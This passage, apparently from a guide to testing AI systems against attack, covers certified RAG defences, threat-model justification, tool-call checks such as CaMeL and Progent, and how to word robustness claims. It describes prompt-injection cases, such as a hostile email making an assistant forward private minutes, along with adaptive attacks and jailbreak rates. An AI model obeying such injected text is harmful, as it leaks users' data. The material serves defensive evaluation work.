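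An email sender could also use the defence to block the assistant. If the filter checks the email along with the user's request, one flagged sentence in the email could get the whole harmless request rejected. Kumar and colleagues do not certify that safe prompts stay safe under attack, because a user has little reason to make their own request look harmful. A third party such as the email sender may have a reason to do so.

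### Voting over retrieved passages

Many assistants use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software looks up relevant passages and the model bases its answer on them. Normally, the model reads all the passages together, so a single hostile passage can determine the whole answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence called RobustRAG, in which the model answers from each passage separately and the software combines the answers so that no single passage has much influence.

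For multiple-choice questions, the software combines the answers by a simple vote. Suppose an employee asks how much notice to give before taking leave, and the software retrieves ten handbook passages. The attacker can add one passage, which may push out the lowest-ranked genuine one. Of the nine genuine passages that remain, six lead the model to answer "14 days" and three "7 days". The attacker's passage can add one vote to "7 days", but "14 days" still wins by 6 to 4.

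If the attacker can add two passages, only the top eight genuine ones are sure to remain. If their votes split 5 to 3, the two hostile passages can make it 5 to 5, so there is no guarantee. In general, the winner's lead among the remaining genuine passages must be larger than the number of hostile ones. This is less strict than the rule for image bands, which doubles the number of affected votes because a patch can turn a vote for the right label into a vote against it. An added passage can't change the answers the model gives from the remaining genuine ones.

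Free-text answers are harder to count, because "two weeks" and "14 days" mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each word at most once per answer and keeps the words that appear often enough. The model then writes its final answer from those words without seeing the passages. To certify a question, the software sorts the keywords from the genuine passages by count. Suppose the threshold is two and there is one hostile passage. Words with a count of two or more always stay, and words that no genuine passage produced are always dropped, so the attacker decides only whether words with a count of one stay. The software generates an answer for every choice of these words and certifies the question if all the answers are right.

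The table shows results for Llama 2 with ten passages, one of them hostile. RobustRAG used voting for multiple-choice questions and keywords for the other tasks. The first three tests had 100 questions each. The last had 50 biographies, which another language model scored from 0 to 100.

| Task | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, current events | 79% | 78% | 69% |
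| Short answers, current events | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Short answers, general questions | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies (score) | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

RobustRAG barely reduced ordinary accuracy on questions with short answers, but it lowered the biography score by nearly 10 points. A long text often has to combine details from several passages, and some of those details are lost when the software keeps only frequent keywords. With a different model, RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to answer as ordinary RAG.

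The proof assumes a limit on the number of hostile passages among those retrieved. With five hostile passages out of ten, certified accuracy fell to zero. The limit applies to passages rather than attackers or documents, so one person with five web pages may supply five hostile passages. One long document can also supply several if the software splits it. The tester should therefore count how many passages a single author can get into the results for one question.

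The main proof covers attackers who add passages. An attacker who can edit existing passages could change or remove the most useful one instead of the lowest-ranked one, so that case requires a separate proof. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker doesn't control the user's question, because every separate answer depends on it.

### A 2026 method that certifies something else

RobustRAG needs a separate answer for every passage or group of passages. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, avoid this extra computation by combining the passages before the model writes anything:

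1. The software retrieves *K* passages and forms every possible subset of *n* passages.
2. It converts each subset into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, which can be treated as a point in space.
3. It looks for the point with the smallest surrounding ball that contains more than half of all the points.
4. It averages the representations of the passages in that subset, giving more weight to those closest to the question, and passes the result to the model.

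A few hostile passages should have little influence if the subsets are small enough that most contain none of them. Ten passages form 45 subsets of two. If two passages are hostile, 28 of the 45 subsets are clean, meaning they contain no hostile passage, and this is a majority. If three are hostile, only 21 are clean, which is less than half. With subsets of three, two hostile passages are enough to prevent a clean majority, since only 56 of the 120 subsets are clean.

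The certificate limits how far the attack can move the chosen point, measured as an angle. Tan and colleagues prove that the shift is at most three times a radius that their algorithm computes. The angle can never exceed 180 degrees, so the limit is informative only if the radius is below 60 degrees. Even a small shift could still change the model's answer, whereas RobustRAG's guarantee covers the answer itself.

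In tests on a public set of search questions with 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, PRA-RAG answered 71% of questions correctly, and the attacks succeeded 1% of the time. Tan and colleagues measured these rates for the attacks they tried, and the rates are not certified. They focus on passages with false information and leave out prompt injection.

It is unclear which assumption the proof needs. The paper's threat model requires only that a majority of subsets be clean, and it allows clean and hostile passages to lie close together. Later, the paper relies on a "geometric separability assumption" to keep the chosen point near the clean subsets. An attacker can write a false passage that closely resembles the true ones, so a developer should find out whether the guarantee still holds in that case before using it.

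### Combining certificates with attacks

Xiang and colleagues argue that there is no need to attack PatchCleanser, because certified accuracy is already a lower bound on accuracy under every attack in the threat model. This is right if the developer needs only the lower bound. Testing with an attack also gives an upper bound, and the worst-case accuracy on the same test cases must lie between the two.

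| Defence | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under the attacks tried |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser on traffic signs, normal training | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| PatchCleanser on traffic signs, trained with masks | 60.0% | 85.7% |
| RobustRAG with Llama 2, short answers on current events | 34% | 64% |

In the first row, the proof fails for 95% of the signs, but the patches Saxena and Verma tried caused errors on only about a quarter. Most of the signs are therefore neither proven robust nor shown to be vulnerable. A stronger attack would lower the upper bound on the share of robust signs, while a better proof or a more suitable classifier would raise the lower bound.

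If an attack that stays within the stated region changes a certified result, the code, the proof or the description of the region is wrong. A tester can check for such mistakes by attacking a sample of certified cases, including some with patches of the maximum size at the edges of the masks, or suffixes with the maximum number of tokens. To learn what happens outside the guarantee, the tester can repeat the attack with a second patch, or with one more token or hostile passage than the limit allows.

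## Justifying the threat model and wording the claim

A low attack success rate is reassuring only if real attackers have no more access than the test gave them. The tester has to justify that assumption separately, because the test can't establish it. For example, a test in which the attacker can't edit the staff handbook provides no evidence about who can edit it in practice.

### Four questions about every limit

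For each part of the input that the attacker may not change, the justification should explain what keeps the attacker out, who enforces this, how the tester checked it and what happens if it fails. For the outside sender in the email example, the answers might look like this:

| Part the sender can't write | What keeps the sender out | Who enforces it | How the tester checked | What happens if it fails |
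|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | The employee's login | The IT department | Sent requests to the server with no login and with an expired one | The sender can give the assistant orders directly |
| Chat-template tokens | The server converts markers to ordinary characters | The assistant's developers | Emailed every marker, in the subject, body and attachments, and read the logged tokens | Any email can imitate a request from the user |
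| Handbook passages | Editing rights | The personnel department | Compared the list of editors with the current staff list | Hostile text reaches everyone who asks about that topic |
| Emails from other people | The logins of their mail accounts | Several outside companies | Could not check | The sender controls several emails, perhaps including one from a trusted colleague |

When nobody can check a limit, as in the last row, the tester should assume that it will sometimes fail and test that case too. Here, that means a run with two or three hostile emails, one of them from a colleague's address. The last column also shows which checks deserve the most time. A fault in the marker conversion, for example, would help anyone who can send an email, not only someone who has stolen a mail account.

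Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, likewise ask researchers to state what access the attacker has to every component of the system, listing read and write access separately. They reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences and found the word "access" used very loosely. One paper gives the attacker both "no access to the target model" and "API access to the target model" in the same sentence.

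### Strong and weak grounds for a limit

The best reason to assume that an attacker can't control part of the input is that the system prevents it. For example, if the server rejects every request that contains a partly written reply, skill and patience won't help an attacker submit one. The tester can try to break this rule and look for another way around it.

Cost is a weaker reason to assume that an attacker controls only part of the input. Suppose a shopping site accepts reviews only from customers who have bought the product. A seller who wants to plant ten hostile reviews needs ten accounts and ten orders, which is possible but expensive. The limit holds only while the attack is worth less than it costs, so the justification should include estimates of both amounts and the date they were last checked.

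The number of queries is a poor measure of an attacker's effort by itself. In their 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues described a contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on expertise, which a query count doesn't measure.

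Other researchers' use of the same limit is an even weaker justification. A shared limit makes results comparable, but it may have become common because it was easy to study. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers and found that most assumed one of a few kinds of access, while several kinds that matter in practice had received little study.

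The weakest reason for limiting how much of the input the attacker controls is that the limit suits the attack code. GCG's 20-token suffix is a sensible default for an experiment, but no chatbot limits users to 20 tokens.

The limits in a single test often rest on several of these grounds. For example, the software may confine the sender to one email, while the tester took the 800-query limit from a paper and the text length from a default setting. The tester should justify each limit separately, so that a strong reason for confining the sender to one email doesn't make an arbitrary length limit seem justified.

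### The dispute over realistic attackers

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that anyone who studies a kind of attacker for security reasons must give at least one convincing example of a real one. They sort attackers by what the finished input must still do:

- *Look identical to the original.* They found no convincing example of an attacker who needs this.
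- *Keep the original content.* Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but the viewers will put up with cropping or a strange border.
- *Look or sound innocent.* A television advert might contain a hidden command for a voice assistant.
- *Carry a payload.* Spam must still advertise something, and malware must still run.
- *Nothing at all.* A thief can hold anything in front of a stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition.

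These limits define the allowed set by content rather than by region. The boxing pirate can change every pixel of the video by far more than the small amounts most defence papers allowed. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers that used some version of this small-change rule.

Gilmer and colleagues also showed how much this rule can leave out. The best defence at the time for images of handwritten digits had withstood many attempts to break it with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They changed the background pixels freely but left the digit and a narrow margin around it untouched. The classifier's accuracy fell to 0%, although a person could still read every digit. In a second attack, they drew a line across the image at a random angle. This attack needed no knowledge of the model and took a median of six queries to cause an error.

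A real attacker may also have an easier option than fooling the model. Researchers have designed stickers that make a classifier misread a stop sign, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that it is simpler to knock the sign over. Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023) similarly argues that stealing a model by breaking into the computer that stores it is easier than reconstructing it from carefully chosen queries.

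Athalye and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of making the attacker unrealistically weak. They argue that a convincing threat model at least lets the attacker know the model's architecture and training method and query the model. They also reject artificial limits on computation. If an attack takes ten seconds against one defence and one second against another, but works equally well on both, they don't count the first defence as more robust.

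Apruzzese and colleagues think that laboratory attackers are often too sophisticated. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also examined phishing pages that had confused a security company's detector in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and when they looked closely at some of the others, they found tricks that had been known for decades. But when they ask in their talk whether real attackers compute gradients, they answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)." A company usually sees only the finished page and can't tell how its author made it.

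In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) object that researchers grant attackers almost any access while expecting defences to be nearly perfect. One of their examples is a published attack on software that detects improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who knows the detection model completely and makes extra record requests to hide an improper one. When the attacker had the full log of requests, the improper request escaped detection 77% of the time and the extra requests 100% of the time. With only part of the log, the rates fell to 70% and 25%.

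Eykholt and colleagues calculate that even 30% of one week's log is about 24,700 requests, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140. An attacker with access to the model and the log would probably need help from the IT staff, and with that help could bypass the detector altogether. Such an attack mainly shows that the hospital has a different security problem.

They also argue that attackers have to explore a system before they can exploit it, and that defenders can often detect this exploration. This is a fair point about a hosted product whose operator sees every query, but it doesn't apply to attacks prepared on a downloaded copy of the model, as the screen patches were.

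### What the two sides share

All of these researchers want precise threat models, but Gilmer and colleagues mainly object that test attackers can change too little, while Apruzzese and Eykholt and their colleagues object that these attackers know too much and can send too many queries. A jailbreak test that gives the attacker the model's weights but allows only a suffix assumes too much knowledge and too little freedom to change the input, since few users of a hosted chatbot have the weights and all of them can reword a request.

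The argument about gradients therefore doesn't help a tester choose the region. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models an attacker without gradients as one who runs much the same search as GCG but picks the candidate changes at random, and who can still change the same parts of the file. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors are too impractical to justify expensive defences. But it also describes simple blind changes, which need neither queries nor knowledge of the model, as the most practical attacks. For language models, the strongest searches described earlier mostly rewrite text and need no gradients either.

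Apruzzese and colleagues accept that research may assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, but they want companies to deal with likely attacks first because testing is expensive. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, suggests a way to account for likelihood when choosing a defence. If the defence lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by *c* and raises accuracy under attack by *g*, it reduces total errors when the share of attacked inputs is above *c* / (*c* + *g*). With a loss of 2 percentage points and a gain of 18, that share is 10%. For one real defence, Gilmer and colleagues put the share at 7.1%. The formula treats all errors as equally serious, which is wrong if an error on an attacked input can empty a bank account.

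Athalye and Eykholt still disagree about whether protection outside the model should count. Account bans and spam filters shouldn't count towards a claim that a *model* is robust, because the next product to use the model may have neither. They may count towards a claim that a *product* is robust if the attacks in the test had to get past them. Published attack success rates can also be too high for a product. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that black-box attacks worked less well on commercial image services than research papers had suggested.

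A reasonable default is to let the attacker control the same part of the input that an attacker could control in the product, assume they know everything that could leak, and limit their attempts only where the product does. Tests can then be ordered by how likely each attack is.

### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

Some defences control what a model can do if a hostile email fools it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these defences, all of which put a check between the model and its tools.

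Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send meeting minutes to Anna, but a hostile email contains an instruction to send them to a different address. The model follows that instruction and calls the mail tool. Before the tool runs, separate software checks the call and blocks it because the recipient's address came from an email, which the rules forbid.

The systems differ in how they decide:

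- *CaMeL* labels each piece of data with its origin and with who may read it. A special program runs the agent's plan and checks the labels at every tool call.
- *FIDES* attaches labels for trustworthiness and secrecy. These carry over to anything the agent derives from the data.
- *Progent* has rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. It doesn't track where the arguments came from.

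With such a check, the sender still controls only one email, but its text can cause less harm. The developer's claim about harmful actions now depends on a rule that the system enforces rather than on how the model responds to the text.

The published results look strong. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Progent lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded, but CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens.

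The field lacks an independent adaptive test that treats all these defences alike. Narisetty and colleagues warn in their summary that every one was validated only on static benchmarks, with attacks that existed before the defence. Earlier defences had looked equally good on such benchmarks before adaptive attacks broke them. But the rest of their paper reports that Progent's developers had tested it with adaptive attacks of their own, which succeeded about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time, and that other researchers had tested Progent and CaMeL on harder, changing tasks.

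Narisetty and colleagues ran a small test on Progent, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the agent. Their attack targeted the only part of Progent that depends on a language model. This part writes the rules and can relax them after reading tool results. The injected text described the harmful action as a routine step that the user had already approved. The table gives average success rates over three runs.

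| AgentDojo tasks | No defence | Progent, benchmark's attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack succeeded less often on average than the fixed one, but an attacker who knows the defence can always use the fixed text. Taking the better attack for each group of tasks gives an average success rate of 4.8%, so the adaptive attack's 2.6% is too low for an informed attacker. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the polite disguise also made the agent less likely to obey, and they admit that the low rate may reflect a weak attack. The office tasks provide no evidence about Progent because the attack failed on them even without a defence.

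Progent also made the agent less useful. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. The results come from one small model and eight user tasks per group. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its authors work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds defences of this kind.

Their criticism matters most for the parts of a defence that an attacker's words can influence. If a fixed rule forbids all outgoing mail, no wording will get a message out through the mail tool, and a tester can confirm this by calling the tool directly. Attacks from a static benchmark add little to that check. Adaptive search is best used where wording can matter, such as when a language model writes the rules, when a user has to approve an action, or when the attacker's goal needs only actions that the rules allow.

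Some weaknesses remain even if the check never makes a mistake. It can't stop a hostile document from producing a misleading summary, because writing one involves no forbidden action. If an employee pastes a stranger's text into the side panel, the system may label it as the employee's own. Some tasks also require the agent to act on untrusted text, such as adding a meeting to the calendar when an email proposes one. CaMeL's developers also demonstrated two ways to leak information past their own checks. A claim about such a defence should therefore specify which actions the defence blocks, rather than describe the agent as safe from prompt injection in general.

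### What zero successes in 100 cases shows

Suppose an attack fails in all 100 test cases. If its true success rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 2.95%

When no attack succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases. Zero successes in 300 cases give a bound of about 1%, and a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 cases.

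A rate just under 3% may still be too high. An attack that succeeds 2.95% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. A company that receives 10,000 emails containing the attack should expect about 295 of them to succeed.

The calculation also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the situations the claim covers. A hundred cases made by repeating ten user requests ten times each may contain much less information than a hundred independent requests. If the repetitions always give the same result, there are effectively only ten cases, and the upper bound is 26%.

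Above all, the upper bound applies only to the attacks the tester ran. If five attacks all fail on the same 100 cases, the bound covers an attacker who tries those five but not one who tries a sixth. For example, an evolutionary search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini after AgentDojo's fixed attack had failed every time.

### Three claims rewritten

Athalye and colleagues recommend making specific claims that others can test. Their example gives the classifier's accuracy, the largest change allowed to a pixel and the attacker's knowledge of the model. When the attacker controls only part of the input, a claim should name the region, the positions tried, what the attacker could read, the search budget and the worst result. The three examples below use invented figures.

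The first claim is sound but incomplete: "One hostile email made our assistant forward a private message in 6 of 200 tests." A full version would be:

> An outsider who wrote the subject and body of one email got the assistant to forward a private message in 6 of 200 tests (3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 6%). The attacker knew our system prompt and defences but couldn't see the user's request. We tried placing the attack text in the subject line and at the start, middle and end of the body. For each position, we optimised one text with 800 queries on 50 practice requests, then tried it once on each of 200 new requests. The attack succeeded most often from the subject line, both on the practice requests and in the final test.

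The second claim is too broad: "Our assistant is immune to prompt injection." The evidence is 100 tests with one fixed text at the end of an email. These tests support only this:

> In 100 tests, one fixed text at the end of one email's body never got the assistant to forward a private message. The attacker saw neither the user's request nor the system prompt. We made one attempt per test and did not search for better wording. With 95% confidence, this text succeeds less than 3% of the time on similar emails and requests. We have not tested other texts, other positions or attachments.

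The third claim is too narrow: "Suffixes of 20 tokens jailbreak our chatbot on only 2% of requests." This is true, but users can write the whole message, and the developer also has results for that attacker:

> A user who could write the whole message jailbroke the chatbot on at least 150 of 200 requests (75%). The user could reword the request, add text anywhere and read every reply, but couldn't see the system prompt. We allowed 100 attempts per request. When the user could add only 20 tokens at the end, the success rate was 2%, but our product does not enforce that limit.

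If the developer had tested only suffixes, they could honestly keep the 2% figure in the claim, but they should explain that users can do more than add a suffix and give no figure for those other attacks.

The search budget should also specify which system the search ran against. In one set of tests, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) optimised the attack text against an undefended model and then tried it on the defended one, which the paper calls a non-adaptive test. Eight hundred queries used in this way are weaker evidence than 800 queries to the defended system.

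### Changes that require a new justification

A justification describes the product on the day the tester checked it. Some later changes to the product give an attacker new access even though the model stays the same.

| Change | What an attacker may gain | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool, such as a calendar | A new region, since strangers can write invitations, and new actions to misuse | Find out who writes the tool's output and description, then test both |
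| A new file type, such as PDF | Text that people don't see, in comments, hidden layers or pictures | Log what the software extracts from the file and passes to the model |
| A new interface option | Write access to the start of the reply or to earlier turns, or more detailed feedback | Try the option with an ordinary account, then repeat the search with it |
| Release of the model's weights | Gradients and unlimited private practice, plus every region in the attacker's own copy | Repeat the attack with gradients, and make a separate claim for downloaded copies |
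| A change to the defence | Weaknesses that the old search had no reason to look for | Run a new adaptive attack on the changed system |

Interface options are easy to overlook when they change only what the attacker can read. Suya and colleagues distinguish services that return a single label from those that return scores for some or all labels. Scores make a search much easier to guide, because the attacker can see whether a failed attempt came close. A chatbot option that shows users the probability of each word would help an attacker in the same way, without adding any tokens to the region the attacker controls.

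The developer should prepare the new justification before releasing any weights, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. After the release, an outside sender can optimise an email in private, where the company can't count queries or ban accounts.

Some changes involve no new software. The personnel department might let a contractor edit the handbook, or a mail provider might drop a login check. The people named under "who enforces it" will know about such changes, so the tester should ask them to report any, and should check with them again before repeating the claim.
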